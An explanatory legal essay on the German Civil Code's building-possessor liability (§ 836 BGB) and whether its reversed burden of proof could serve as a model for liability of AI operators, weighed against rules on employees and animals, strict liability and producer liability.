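# German building-possessor liability (§ 836 BGB) as a model for AI liability

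## What § 836 BGB requires of a building's possessor

Section 836 of the German Civil Code (*Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*, BGB) makes the possessor of land liable when a building on it collapses or sheds parts because of faulty construction or poor maintenance. To avoid compensating the victim, the possessor must prove that they took due care. The rule has been in force since 1900, and §§ 837 and 838 extend it to some people who do not possess the land. Courts have considered it in cases involving roofs, scaffolding, cranes and gravestones. Some German scholars also cite it, along with the code's rules on employees and animals, when discussing who should pay for harm from AI systems.

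### Fault, presumed fault and strict liability

The victim of an accident normally bears the loss. According to teaching notes from the Universität des Saarlandes, the victim can pass it on only where the law supplies a reason, such as another person's wrongdoing or a lawful but dangerous activity whose risk has come true.

Under *fault liability* in § 823(1) BGB, a person who intentionally or negligently and unlawfully injures someone's life, body, health, freedom or property must pay for the damage. Many accidents happen because someone failed to act, for example by not repairing a roof. For these cases the courts developed the *safety duty* (*Verkehrspflicht*), which requires anyone who creates a danger, or lets one persist in an area they control, to take reasonable measures to protect others from it. The claimant normally has to prove the injury, the breach of duty, the fault and the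 causal link.

If the judge has heard all the evidence and still cannot tell whether the defendant was careless, the party who bears the burden of proof on that point loses. Under § 823 that party is the claimant. A *reversed burden of proof* shifts the burden, and with it the risk of an unresolved fact, to the defendant.

*Presumed-fault liability* reverses the burden of proof in this way. The law presumes that the defendant breached a duty of care, and the defendant escapes liability by proving the opposite, which lawyers call *exculpation*. The Universität Würzburg's *Skriptum BGB IIb* (2023) rightly classes this as a variant of fault liability, because a defendant who can prove they were careful pays nothing. An exercise sheet from the same university puts § 836 in this group, along with the rules on employees, on parents and other supervisors, and on working animals.

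Under *strict liability* (*Gefährdungshaftung*), whoever runs a source of danger is liable for the harm it causes, even if they did everything right. The usual example is the keeper of a motor vehicle under § 7 of the Road Traffic Act. Strict liability still has limits. In a judgment of December 2023, available through Omnilex (2023), the Federal Court of Justice (*Bundesgerichtshof*, Germany's highest civil court) held that a vehicle fire must have some causal connection with the operation of the vehicle or with one of its working parts, and that it is not enough that cars burn easily.

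### What the claimant has to show

The statute covers a building "or any other structure attached to a plot of land", in the translation on LawEuro (2021). Courts read the second phrase broadly. *Kranarme müssen gesichert sein!* (Wondracek and Hörnig), a teaching case that follows a 2025 judgment of the Higher Regional Court of Frankfurt, applies it to a tower crane. The crane is not a building, because it does not enclose a space that shelters anyone, but it is a structure, because someone assembled it for a purpose, by the rules of a craft and in connection with the ground. A loose connection is enough, and the crane's ballast provided it. *Unerlaubte Handlungen* (Engelmann, 1910), an early commentary on the BGB, lists walls, fences, dams, wells, power lines, fairground carousels and shop signs. *Die Gebäudehaftung* (Petershagen, 2000) adds later disputes over a carport, defective shower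 cubicles and unstable gravestones.

The structure must collapse, or a part must come loose from it, and that movement must cause the harm. § 836 applies if a falling slate hits a pedestrian. It does not apply if a cyclist rides into the slate an hour after it lands, as the Reichsgericht, the supreme court of the time, decided in 1910. The cyclist has to rely on § 823 instead.

The harm must be death, injury to body or health, or damage to a thing. § 836 does not cover purely financial loss, such as the revenue a shop loses while the street is closed. In the crane case, the counterweight broke through a supermarket roof, injured a customer and killed her daughter. The mother could claim under § 836 for her own injuries, but she needed a separate provision, § 844, to claim for the funeral and her bereavement.

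Finally, defective construction or inadequate maintenance must have caused the collapse. "Defective" describes the structure's condition and implies no blame. A wall can be defective because a long-dead builder mixed bad mortar. According to Engelmann, § 836 does not cover accidents caused solely by an earthquake, a storm or sinking ground, but the defect need not be the only cause, so § 836 applies if a storm tears off tiles that were already loose.

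The claimant must prove all of this, including the defect. According to Engelmann, the law presumes that the possessor was at fault and that this fault led to the harm, but not that the building was defective or that the defect caused the damage. A claimant who cannot prove a defect therefore loses regardless of how careful the possessor was.

Courts soften this with *prima facie evidence* (*Anscheinsbeweis*), an inference from the way such accidents typically happen. Wondracek and Hörnig allow the inference where a structure fails for no particular reason, or under influences that must be expected, even if only rarely. A properly assembled crane on firm ground falls only in exceptional circumstances, such as a catastrophic storm or a collision with another machine, and neither had occurred. The spring clips that held the securing bolts were also too short. Nobody could establish whether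 the bolt that came loose had contained a clip, but this did not harm the claimant's case, because the assembly was defective whether the clip was missing or too short.

Prima facie evidence is weaker than a reversed burden of proof. To rebut it, the defendant only has to prove facts that make a different course of events seriously possible, not prove the opposite. The Higher Regional Court of Munich held in a fire case that a merely theoretical possibility is not enough (Gesetze Bayern, 2025).

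### Who answers for the building

LawEuro's translation titles § 836 "Liability of the owner of a plot of land", which is misleading because the third paragraph makes the *possessor* liable, meaning the person who holds the land as their own. That person is usually the owner. But an heir who does not yet know of the inheritance owns a house without possessing it in this sense, and someone who wrongfully holds land as their own is liable without owning it. If several people possess the land together, the victim can demand the full sum from any of them.

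Under § 836(2), a former possessor, such as someone who has sold a crumbling house, remains liable if the collapse happens within a year after their possession ended. They are not liable if they prove that they took due care while in possession, or that a later possessor could have averted the danger by taking due care. The former and current possessors may both be liable for the same accident.

Under § 837, someone who possesses a building or structure on another's land in the exercise of a right is liable "anstelle" (in place) of the land's possessor (Lexmea, *§ 837 BGB*). Engelmann gives examples from the Reichsgericht: an innkeeper with a restaurant tent on a rented pitch, and a contractor with scaffolding on a client's land. The rule normally doesn't cover an ordinary tenant, because the landlord has to maintain the house and the tenancy covers both house and land. In the crane case,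 § 837 applied to the firm that owned the crane and had rented it out, although a construction company was using it.

Section 838 imposes the same liability on anyone who takes over the maintenance of the building for the possessor, and on anyone who has to maintain it because they hold a right to use it. The first group can include a property manager, and the second a person with a life interest in the house. Both face the same presumption as the possessor and can rebut it in the same way.

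### How strict the courts are about exculpation

According to Wondracek and Hörnig, possessors must prove that they took every measure that was technically necessary and suitable for detecting the danger of collapse in time and countering it. A general assurance that the house was in good repair is not enough. The crane's owner failed this test because it had supplied the short clips and, as a firm that rents out cranes, should have known that they could not hold the bolts. An independent expert had found no serious fault in the crane the day before the accident, but this did not exculpate the owner.

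The Reichsgericht ruled similarly early on, and Petershagen agrees with an earlier study that the Federal Court of Justice builds on the Reichsgericht's case law in many respects. Under the rulings Engelmann collects, the care a possessor owes depends on the building's condition and location and on the danger to others, so inspections every ten years may be too infrequent. A building contractor could not exculpate itself by posting a foreman to watch the scaffolding. Choosing a competent expert is not always enough either.

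Other possessors have shown that they took enough care. In 1904 the Reichsgericht cleared a possessor whose inspection had revealed no damage or danger, and in 1910 it held that a buyer need not have a house thoroughly examined immediately after taking it over. Laypeople often meet the standard by hiring an expert they have no reason to distrust. A possessor who did not take proper care can also avoid liability by proving that such care would not have prevented the accident. The courts demand a lot of possessors, but they have not made liability under § 836 strict in practice.

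### A roof tile in a storm

Suppose a storm lifts a tile from a house and drops it on a parked car. Petershagen calls falling roof parts the textbook case, and the Roman jurist Ulpian already discussed it. A dispute of this kind reached the Federal Court of Justice in 1993, and the Higher Regional Court of Düsseldorf then had to decide it again.

Under § 823 the car's owner must prove that the possessor of the house breached a safety duty, for instance by leaving the roof unchecked for years. If the possessor had hired a roofer, the owner must prove a failure in how the possessor dealt with the roofer. *Die ungesicherte Bauruine* (Rehm and Aden, 2009), an exam case about tiles that fall from a derelict house, explains that a possessor may delegate the safety duty but must still choose, instruct and supervise the contractor properly. An outsider will find it hard to prove a failure in any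 of this. Prima facie evidence can help here too. According to *Regeln des Beweises des ersten Anscheins bei Verletzung der Verkehrssicherungspflicht* (1994), a report by HVBG, the federation of industrial accident insurers, the Federal Court of Justice allows such evidence where a safety duty is meant to guard against a typical danger and that very danger occurs. This brings § 823 closer to § 836, but the claimant still bears the burden of proving the breach.

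When a car is damaged by a falling roof tile, § 836 requires the car's owner to prove that the tile came off the building, that it hit the car and that a defect in the roof was at least part of the reason. The strength of the wind helps to show whether there was a defect. The insurance journal schadenprisma (2012) notes that even in wind zone 1, Germany's calmest, buildings must withstand force 9 on the Beaufort scale, or 75 to 88 kilometres an hour. A tile that comes off in a weaker wind points to a defect. A stronger storm does not automatically excuse the possessor. Haftpflichtkasse's *Haftungsrisiken von Gebäudebesitzern bei Sturm* (2019) reports a case in which about 60 tiles fell from a church on to a parked car at force 10. The car's insurer paid and sued the church, which blamed a whirlwind and pleaded force majeure. The Regional Court of Stuttgart found for the insurer in 2016.

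Once the defect is established, the possessor must prove due care. Suppose the possessor claims to have had the roof checked two years ago, but the roofer has gone out of business and no invoice survives, so the judge cannot tell whether the check took place. The possessor then loses under § 836, whereas the car's owner would lose under § 823. If the invoice is found and shows a competent inspection that found no problems, the car's owner will probably bear the loss under either rule.

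German law has no general strict liability rule for roofs. If it did, the possessor in that last situation would have to pay despite the invoice. A freak tornado might still excuse them, because strict liability statutes often exempt force majeure, as the Road Traffic Act does.

### The neighbouring rules on employees and animals

Two other provisions of the code place a similar burden on people in charge of a source of harm. One is § 831, which makes a principal liable for harm that an assistant unlawfully causes while carrying out a task. This liability rests on the principal's own presumed carelessness in choosing or supervising the assistant, so an employer who proves they were careful can avoid it even if the employee made a mistake.

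Under § 833 BGB, the keeper of a pet is strictly liable, while the keeper of a domestic animal that serves their occupation or livelihood, such as a farmer's cow, is liable for presumed fault. In both cases the harm must stem from the typical danger of animals, which OLG Bamberg's *Ein selbsttätigen Verhalten eines Tieres kann auch in einem krankheitsbedingten unkontrollierten Kotabsatz* (2021) describes as the animal's own unpredictable or instinctive behaviour. In a 2009 judgment against a farmer, reproduced by the accident insurers' association DGUV, the Federal Court of Justice held that the legislature may treat the two kinds of keeper differently, especially since keepers of working animals must meet strict requirements to rebut the presumption of fault.

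| Rule | Who is liable | For what | What the law presumes | How one is exculpated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| § 831 | Principal | Harm that an assistant unlawfully causes in carrying out a task | Carelessness in choosing, supervising or equipping the assistant, and its causal role | Proof of due care, or that the harm would have occurred anyway |
| § 833, sentence 1 | Keeper of a pet | Harm from the typical danger of animals | Nothing; liability is strict | Not possible |
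| § 833, sentence 2 | Keeper of a working animal | Harm from the typical danger of animals | Carelessness in supervising the animal, and its causal role | Proof of due care, or that the harm would have occurred anyway |
| § 836 | Possessor of the land | Harm from a collapse or falling parts, if a defect contributed | Carelessness in averting the danger, and its causal role | Proof of due care, or that the harm would have occurred anyway |

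§ 836 is the only one of these rules that requires the victim to prove a defect. Someone harmed by a bolting horse, for example, does not have to prove that anything was wrong with the horse.

### Why the code reversed the burden

The drafters could have chosen a stricter rule. The French Code civil of 1804, which was also the model for the law of Baden, made the owner liable whenever a building collapsed because of bad maintenance or faulty construction. The German code kept the requirement of fault and only shifted the burden of proof to the possessor.

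Two neighbouring rules indicate that the drafters based liability on control over the building. Engelmann, who relies on the drafting papers, explains that § 837 singles out the possessor of the building because only that person can take the necessary precautions. He also explains that the one-year rule for former possessors prevents anyone from escaping responsibility by giving up possession. The reversed burden of proof fits the same idea, although this is an inference from the neighbouring rules. The person who controls a house knows when the roof was last repaired and who inspected it, and can keep the records. A passer-by can see that a tile has fallen and perhaps that the roof is rotten, but cannot find out what the possessor did about it.

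§ 836 held possessors to the ordinary standard of care. In 1902 the Reichsgericht described it as one application of a general principle: people must answer for damage from their things in so far as they should have prevented it with fair regard for others. That case concerned a tree, which is not a structure, and the court used the principle to develop the safety duty under § 823. The duty thus extended beyond buildings but the presumption of fault did not, so a person whose car is hit by a falling tree must still prove carelessness. In its fowl pest judgment of 1968, however, as Petershagen recounts, the Federal Court of Justice extended the burden of proof in § 836 to producers of manufactured goods whom victims sue under § 823.

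## The case for applying the building rule to AI operators

In the fowl pest case of 1968, thousands of a farmer's hens died after a vet gave them a vaccine that contained live virus. The farmer could prove that the vaccine was defective, but not what had gone wrong inside the producer's plant. The Federal Court of Justice held that the farmer still had to prove the defect and the causal link, but that the producer had to prove it was not at fault.

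The court decided the vaccine claim under § 823, not § 836, and shifted only the burden of proving fault to the defendant. But Petershagen traces that reversed burden to § 836, and Mayrhofer (2023) similarly describes producer liability as modelled on §§ 836 and following in *Außervertragliche Haftung für fremde Autonomie*, a Munich dissertation on liability for people, animals and machines. She adds that producers face the reversed burden only for defects that arise in their own organisation, whereas the possessor of a house faces it even if a builder caused the defect.

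Neither the 1968 judgment nor § 836 covers an AI *operator*, meaning the person or firm that uses an AI system and controls its use. The judgment concerns *producers*, who make a product and put it on the market, and § 836 concerns structures on land. Unless a special statute applies, such as the one on motor vehicles, the victim of a careless operator has to sue under § 823 and prove the carelessness.

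### The two tests for an analogy

German courts may apply a statute to a case outside its wording only if the law has a gap that the legislature did not intend and the interests at stake are comparable to those in the cases the statute covers.

The German Civil Code took effect in 1900, so its drafters could not have thought of learning software, which suggests an unintended gap. But § 823 already gives the victim a claim, so only help with proof is missing, and the legislature has considered that problem at least once. When Germany regulated autonomous vehicles, the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, proposed a presumption of fault against the technical supervisor who monitors such a vehicle, usually remotely. According to Mayrhofer, the federal government rejected the proposal because a supervisor's means of intervening differ from those of a driver who constantly controls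 the car. This decision concerned only one job in road traffic, but it makes it harder to call every missing presumption an oversight. Under old case law, the presumption also does not extend from a house to the tree beside it, so a court needs a good reason to extend it to software.

The argument that the interests are comparable is stronger. Like the possessor of a house, the operator usually has better access to evidence than the victim. Mayrhofer notes that operators know the system's task and usually the circumstances of its use, and can ask the producer about technical details. They also profit from the system, can influence the risk and can usually insure against it. The victim often sees only the result. If the system learns, it may be unclear even afterwards which data it took in and how it processed them. Under § 823 the victim must also prove that the operator should have recognised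 the danger, which a victim suing the producer does not have to do.

§ 836 also concerns the condition of a thing rather than its behavior. A court asks whether the roof was sound. This fits Zech's view in *Haftung für künstliche Intelligenz* (2020) that AI systems, however complex and powerful, are still tools, and that the law can deal with them without treating them as independent actors.

§ 836 also helps the victim because the origin of the defect does not matter. After an accident with an AI system, an outsider often cannot tell whether the producer shipped a flaw or the operator introduced one. Mayrhofer sees potential in § 836 because it could spare victims from having to distinguish the two.

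A reversed burden of proof would also give operators a reason to keep records. In *Selbststeuernde Fahrzeuge*, lecture slides on self-driving cars, Spindler (2016) names a reversed burden and technical logging as the usual answers when the interaction of software, hardware and people obscures the cause. Under § 823 a missing log generally hurts the claimant, but it would hurt operators if they had to prove that they took due care. Those who could prove it would still pay nothing.

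### How the parts of § 836 would fit

Suppose a logistics firm uses learning robots in its warehouse, and one of them injures a visiting lorry driver. Under a rule modelled on § 836, the driver would have to prove that the robot caused the injury and that a defect in the robot contributed to it. The defect could be in the robot's construction, such as faulty code or unsuitable training data, or in its maintenance, such as a missing update. The firm would then have to prove that it took due care.

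The safety duties that Mayrhofer derives from § 823 indicate what this proof would involve. Operators must install updates that address newly discovered dangers or meet a higher safety standard. If they cannot get a fix, they may have to shut the system down. They must also learn from accidents. If an accident shows that a factory's predictive maintenance system overlooks certain risks, the operator has to respond, for instance with more human checks.

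The other parts of the building rule could also be applied to AI operators. If the firm sold its robots in March and one of them injured someone in October, the one-year rule for former possessors would still allow a claim against the firm. This makes sense if the robot learned the behaviour that caused the injury in the firm's warehouse. § 837 would apply to a contractor that runs its own robots on a client's premises, making it liable in the client's place. § 838 would apply to a service company that has taken over updates and monitoring. Janal, in *Die deliktische Haftung beim Einsatz von Robotern*, similarly distinguishes the person who uses a system from the company that has undertaken to keep it updated and supplied with data.

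The comparison fits some operators better than others. Zech points out that operators who train a learning system themselves have more control over its risks than operators of conventional software, which behaves only as its producer programmed it. He also expects a growing gap between professional operators with special knowledge of the risks and everyone else. A presumption of carelessness is therefore more plausible against the logistics firm than against a household with a robot vacuum cleaner. § 836 has no separate rule for laypeople, but homeowners can often meet its standard of care, and so rebut the presumption, by hiring an expert.

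### Employees, children and animals

§ 831, the rule on employees, is the more popular model. Mayrhofer lists many authors who would apply it to autonomous technology. Like an employee, an AI system carries out a delegated task, follows instructions and works within someone else's organisation. Hacker, who classes AI agents as hybrids between people and tools, also supports this approach. § 831 does not require the employee to be capable of fault, so it does not matter that a machine cannot be blamed.

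However, it requires the assistant to act unlawfully, and a machine has no legal duties to breach. A court could instead ask whether the same conduct would have been careless if the employer had done it. Mayrhofer thinks this test may work for a robot that replaces a human cleaner, but not for a program that detects changes in machinery too small for people to notice. People tend to make similar mistakes, so an employee's lapse suggests that the employee may be less reliable than the employer and needed closer supervision. Machines make different mistakes from people, so a single error that no human would make does not show that using the machine was careless.

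Her other objection is that an employer can question employees, watch them and draw conclusions about how they will behave, whereas a layperson can watch an AI system for weeks without learning how it will decide in a new situation. An expert may be able to tell, but § 831 does not distinguish between experts and laypeople.

Zech (2016), in *Zivilrechtliche Haftung für den Einsatz von Robotern*, objects on more practical grounds. He expects operators to succeed in exculpating themselves once a statute permits the use of autonomous robots, so the presumption would change little. He makes the same objection to § 832, the rule on parents and other supervisors. Janal does not use children as a model, because the law gives them room to develop into responsible adults, whereas society has an interest in keeping the unforeseen actions of AI systems under human control.

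The comparison with animals under § 833 captures the *autonomy risk*, the risk that a learning system behaves in ways nobody could foresee in detail. Zech finds this comparison the most obvious but doubts that it holds. An animal's keeper is closest to the danger and best able to influence it. A consumer with an autonomous robot can decide little more than whether to use it, while the producer can limit its behaviour through programming.

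Mayrhofer adds that the two halves of § 833, on working animals and on pets, belong together. If courts transferred only the rule on working animals, a business with a useful AI system would have to prove that it had taken care, while someone who kept one for amusement would pay only if the victim proved fault. Transferring both halves would make the person who kept one for amusement strictly liable, and in her view only the legislature can introduce strict liability.

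§ 836 avoids these difficulties because it requires no unlawful act by the machine and does not distinguish useful systems from luxuries. However, the victim has to prove a defect.

### What the literature says of § 836 itself

Writers on AI liability have written less about buildings. Spindler's slides recommend reversing the burden of proof in general and do not mention § 836, although Mayrhofer cites a 2022 article by Spindler among the discussions of the analogy. Zech's 2016 chapter compares autonomous robots with employees, children and animals, but not with buildings.

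Zech's 2020 expert opinion for the German Jurists' Forum (*Deutscher Juristentag*), a congress that debates law reform, used § 836 as one of several supports for its proposal, not as the model. According to Mayrhofer, Zech proposed reversing the burden of proof for professional users. He based this on a *Gesamtanalogie*, an argument from a principle that several rules share, drawing on §§ 831, 832 and 836 and the case law on producers.

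Mayrhofer reports that other authors disagree about the analogy. Grützmacher considered it possible in a 2016 article. Günther objected in *Roboter und rechtliche Verantwortung* (2016) that § 836 concerns the risks of gravity, which are not typical of robots. In *Künstliche Intelligenz, Haftung und Kartellrecht* (2021), Veith also rejected a general reversal of the burden of proof based on § 836. Thöne discussed the analogy in *Autonome Systeme und deliktische Haftung* (2020) and favoured reversing the burden for professional users whose technical knowledge and control match the producer's.

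Mayrhofer discusses the analogy for about a page and rejects it as a general rule. She argues that buildings pose a heightened danger, which justifies strict duties and makes a breach more likely, but that not every AI system is so dangerous. Operators may also generally trust that the producer has delivered a sound product, so a defect is weak evidence that the operator was careless. She makes an exception if the defect demonstrably arose while the operator was using the system. This exception does not help victims much, because they would have to prove when the defect arose, and § 836 is attractive because it does not require that proof.

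She would instead let the courts reverse the burden of proof case by case, provided that the operator has better access to the evidence than the victim, the burden is reasonable given the operator's relationship to the risk, and a harmful breach of duty is more likely than not. The last condition depends mainly on how well the operator could control the system. Courts have already reversed the burden for conventional technology without relying on § 836, for example against the operator of a car wash, a hospital that used a wheelchair and the user of a television set. In the car wash case, which the Higher Regional Court of Frankfurt decided in 2017, the operator showed that it was not at fault because the damage came from a defect it could not have detected.

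Mayrhofer thinks that when an autonomous system causes harm, a breach by the operator is usually not the more likely explanation, because the operator could neither foresee nor prevent what happened. This may be different if the operator gives the system precise instructions, trains it further with selected data or can check its decisions before they take effect. The logistics firm might well meet these conditions. Its victim would then get most of the benefit of § 836 without needing to apply it by analogy.

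### Objections from the wording

A delivery robot or a diagnostic program is not "attached to a plot of land", however broadly courts read that phrase. This alone does not rule out an analogy, because analogies extend a rule beyond its wording. Günther's point about gravity is more serious because it concerns the rule's purpose. A building's possessor has to guard against one well-understood event, the fall of the structure or its parts, and can hire someone to inspect for it. An AI system can fail in many ways, and there may be no comparable inspection.

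Possession is hard to apply to software that runs in the cloud. For a physical device, Janal would look to the person who physically controls it and uses it in their own interest, which is close to the possessor in § 836. For software that controls no separate device, she considers the owner of the storage medium an arbitrary choice. She would look instead to whoever can direct the software, which she finds is often the developer or service provider, even if other people use its functions. For many cloud services, a rule modelled on § 836 would therefore apply to the provider rather than the customer.

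The requirement of a defect is the greatest obstacle. Mayrhofer distinguishes between a system that *has* a fault and one that *makes* a mistake. A system that was good enough to use may still misread a traffic sign. Even a victim who proves a defect must also prove that it caused the accident. In her example, a faulty system errs in 5 per cent of cases and a sound one in 1 per cent, so a sound system might have caused the same accident. Ruling this out requires reconstructing how the system reached its decision, which is practically impossible if humans cannot explain its decisions. Since § 836 presumes neither the defect nor its causal role, the victim would still have to prove both, which is the hardest part of the proof.

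Zech suggested a way round this in 2016. He saw good reasons to class autonomous robots as defective by design because nobody can predict their behaviour. The victim would then only have to show that the robot could change its own rules of behaviour. But he made exceptions, such as for robots in enclosed spaces or used by experts, and accepted that a statute could permit wider use. Germany has since passed such a statute for autonomous vehicles, so unpredictability can hardly count as a defect everywhere.

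### A flooded garden

Janal tests liability rules on a smart irrigation hub that uses garden sensors and weather forecasts to calculate how much water the plants need, then switches the sprinklers on and off. While its owner is on a four-week holiday, the system floods the neighbour's land and badly damages the buildings there. The neighbour usually cannot tell whether the cause was a broken sensor, a software error, wrong weather data, a toddler playing with the owner's phone or a hacker who exploited a missed security update.

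Janal does not discuss § 836, which would not apply directly because nothing collapsed or came loose, though the buried pipes might count as a structure attached to the land. The table compares § 823 with a rule that copied § 836 for AI systems. Under both, the neighbour must also prove that the water came from the owner's system and caused the damage.

| Cause | What the neighbour must prove under § 823 | What the neighbour must prove under a § 836-style rule | How the owner could exculpate herself under that rule |
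|---|---|---|---|
| Missed update | The owner carelessly failed to install an available update that would have prevented the flood | The hub had a flaw that contributed to the flood | Proof that she took due care to keep the hub updated, or that the flood would have happened anyway |
| Hacker | The owner carelessly left the hub open to an attack that due care would have prevented | The hub had a weakness that let the hacker in | Proof that she took due care to secure the hub, or that the hacker would have succeeded anyway |
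| Unforeseen learned action | The owner should have foreseen the danger and could have prevented the flood | The learned behaviour was a defect and contributed to the flood | Proof that she supervised the hub with due care, or that supervision would not have helped |

The reversed burden of proof adds less when the courts demand more care. They require people to keep a close watch on washing machines and water inlets, because escaping water can do great damage. Janal therefore concludes that the garden owner breached her safety duty, in which case the neighbour could win under § 823 without any presumption. But Janal considers this standard unrealistic, since people buy these devices so that they need not be present, and she prefers strict liability. If the courts allowed owners to leave a smart hub running unattended, the burden of proof would matter more.

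The rule would matter most for the missed update. Suppose the hub's memory is ruined and nobody can establish whether the owner had installed the latest version. Under § 823 she has to state which precautions she took, as Mayrhofer explains, but the neighbour loses if the truth remains unclear. Under the § 836-style rule the owner loses, provided the neighbour has proved a flaw. Prima facie evidence might help the neighbour prove it, as it did in the crane case, because a sound irrigation system does not normally flood the garden next door.

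A hacker's attack through a known security hole is like a storm that tears off loose tiles. The rule would apply, and the owner would have to prove that she had done what she could to close the hole. If the hacker used a weakness that nobody knew about, the hub may still have been defective, but the owner could avoid liability by proving that she had taken due care. If the hacker had stolen her password, the neighbour might be unable to show any defect in the hub and would have to prove under § 823 that the owner had been careless with the password.

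For the learned action, suppose the family used to turn on the sprinklers every Sunday afternoon so that the children could play in the water. The hub learns the habit, as Janal imagines such systems doing, and keeps watering through a month of heavy rain. The neighbour could argue that the hub was defective because one with soil sensors should not water a soaked lawn. The owner could reply that the hub was designed to learn from her habits and did so. Even if the court found a defect, she would probably escape liability by showing that she had followed the instructions and that the app had reported no errors, since Janal thinks a layperson can reasonably check for little more than error messages and obvious malfunctions. The neighbour would then have no claim against her under either rule.

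## The case for strict liability or producer liability instead

The owner of the irrigation hub that flooded the garden next door would probably pay nothing if she had followed the instructions, even under a rule copied from § 836. Her neighbour would have to sue the producer or bear the loss. Some scholars want to prevent this by making operators strictly liable. Others would hold the producer mainly responsible, because the producer decides how the system behaves.

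### Strict liability for operators

Janal prefers strict liability because people buy smart devices so that they need not watch them. This also counts against letting courts decide case by case how much supervision is due. Close supervision is something hardly anyone will do, but if courts require little, most victims will get no compensation. Under strict liability, courts would not need to decide how much supervision is due.

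The present law also treats similar accidents differently. As Wendehorst (2020) points out, the keeper of a car is strictly liable even if the car drives itself, so autonomous driving leaves no gap in liability. But if a robotic lawnmower runs over a child's foot, the child can rely only on fault liability and producer liability. Strict liability already applies to people who keep pets, so it would not be new to households.

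A defender of presumed fault can accept that laypeople cannot supervise software and still ask why the garden owner should pay for a flood that reasonable care on her part would not have prevented. The usual answer, described in *The Law and Economics of AI Liability* (Buiten, de Streel and Peitz, 2022), is that whoever creates a risk and profits from it should also bear its costs. This argument is more convincing for a logistics firm than for a household that saves an hour of watering a week.

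### Care and the amount of use

Zech also argues, on economic grounds, that fault liability gives people a reason to take the care the courts require, but no reason to do more. Careful users do not pay for the accidents that still happen, so they have no reason to consider whether to use a risky technology at all, or how often. Strict liability makes users pay for those accidents too, so it influences both the level of care and the amount of use.

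Suppose a landscaping firm saves €30 a night by using robot mowers instead of staff. Even if the firm takes all the care the courts require, the mowers cause an average of €40 of harm to other people each night. Under fault liability, the firm pays none of this and keeps using the mowers, although they cost society €10 a night more than they save. Under presumed fault, if the firm fails to prove its care in one case in ten, it pays an average of €4 a night, so the mowers still save it €26. Under strict liability, it pays the full €40, so it stops using the mowers or looks for safer ones.

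Now suppose a new sensor costs €5 a night and halves the harm to €20. Under strict liability the firm has a reason to buy the sensor, because it can then run the mowers at a total cost of €25 and keep €5 of the saving. Under fault liability it has a reason to buy the sensor only if the courts would call it careless not to, and they may not know that the sensor exists. For Zech, the main weakness of fault liability for new technology is that judges set the standard of care, although developers and operators know more about the risks. Strict liability leaves the calculation to the people with that knowledge. An operator who cannot improve the technology can still pay the producer more for a safer version, which gives the producer a reason to develop one.

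Judges also know how the accident turned out, and Zech warns that this can make a danger look more foreseeable than it was. Reversing the burden of proof does not remove this problem, because the judge still has to decide what care was due. Zech objects to courts protecting victims by setting very demanding safety duties, because this would take a decision away from the legislature and leave operators uncertain about what they must do. He calls such uncertainty disastrous for incentives.

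Fault liability can also encourage potential victims to protect themselves, since they bear the loss when nobody was careless. This works only if they understand the danger and can avoid it. Pedestrians, for example, cannot easily avoid delivery robots that use every pavement. In Zech's view, fault liability therefore promotes many new technologies at the victims' expense, as it may have done in early industrialisation. He considers this unjust today and expects it to reduce public acceptance.

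Defenders of presumed fault can reply that courts can treat the decision to use a system as part of due care. A firm that runs an untested robot in a crowded shop may be careless however closely it watches the robot. But this works only for uses that are clearly unreasonable. The landscaping firm's mowers are lawful and well maintained, and a court would find it hard to tell the firm how many nights a year to use them.

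### Risks that nobody could know

Some dangers, which lawyers call *development risks*, only come to light after an accident. Fault liability does not cover them, because it is not careless to miss a danger that no one could have known about. The presumption of fault does not help the victim either, since the operator can rebut it by proving that the danger was unknowable.

Hans-Bernd Schäfer and Claus Ott, who wrote a standard German textbook on the economics of private law, object that strict liability cannot influence behaviour in these cases either, because operators cannot take into account a risk they do not know about. Zech replies that ignorance is a matter of degree. Someone who uses a new learning system knows that it may fail in new ways, even if they do not know how. Strict liability gives that person a reason to test the system first or delay using it.

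His reply is persuasive where testing would reveal something but weaker elsewhere. Strict liability would compensate the victim in both cases, but one can support compensation without believing that it prevents accidents.

### Would strict liability deter innovation?

The most common objection to strict liability is that it discourages people from developing and using new technology. Zech answers that strict liability prohibits nothing, so operators can still use a system as long as they expect the benefits to exceed the harm they must pay for. Regulation could be worse for innovation, since a state that cannot assess a new risk may have to ban the technology or require a permit. He also expects people to accept a technology more readily if they know they will receive compensation.

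He attaches conditions to this. The statute must clearly define which systems it covers and what follows from an accident, and a cap on damages can help make the risk insurable. Operators must also be able to pay. Otherwise a company could put its riskiest robots into a subsidiary with few assets and let it go bankrupt after a serious accident. Compulsory insurance or proof of financial security would prevent this.

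Buiten and colleagues note that strict liability often compensates victims more easily but less fully. Where damages are capped, someone with a very large loss may also have to bring a fault-based claim. A reversed burden of proof would help with that claim if the operator's records are missing, so a legislature could combine it with strict liability.

The reply to the innovation objection also assumes that operators receive most of the benefits of their systems. A hospital that tests a diagnostic program may produce knowledge that helps every other hospital, but it alone pays for the accidents. Strict liability could then lead hospitals to use such programs too little. Presumed fault burdens such a hospital less, provided that it keeps good records.

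### Liability for the producer

Wagner (2022), a professor of private law in Berlin, wants liability for autonomous systems to follow control, which has moved from users to producers. The driver of an ordinary car decides when to brake, but the producer of a self-driving car has largely made that decision in advance for every car that runs the same software. He also rejects comparing robots to animals, which fits this view because a robot, unlike a dog, has a producer who designed it.

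Buiten and colleagues argue on economic grounds that producers of autonomous systems have more control over how their products perform than producers of mechanical goods do, which may justify giving them more of the responsibility. A passenger who had to pay for a self-driving car's mistakes could do little except use the car less, whereas the producer can correct a mistake in the whole fleet.

The EU's Product Liability Directive of 1985 already makes producers liable without fault. In 2024 the EU replaced it with rules for products marketed after 9 December 2026. The victim has to prove that the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. Zech therefore sees product liability as liability for a breach of duty, even though the victim need not prove fault. The German statute that implements the 1985 directive also exempts defects that nobody could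 have discovered when the product came on to the market. Anyone who wants producer liability to cover unknowable risks would have to remove that exemption.

Defectiveness is hard to define for a learning system. A court could ask whether a careful human would have avoided the accident. Wagner instead proposes a system-based standard, under which the court judges the system's overall performance rather than the single mistake. Suppose a fleet of delivery robots injures 20 people a year on routes where human couriers would injure 50, and one robot hits a pedestrian whom any courier would have seen. The robot looks defective by the human standard but may not be by the system-based one, because the same software prevents many other accidents.

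Judging a robot against comparable systems rather than against a human gives producers better incentives. If producers had to pay whenever a robot made a mistake that a human would not make, they might hold back a product that makes the streets safer. The standard could also make producers liable for a system that does better than humans but much worse than comparable systems. However, comparing every system with the best one on the market would make all the others defective, so the courts would have to decide how much worse than the best a system may be.

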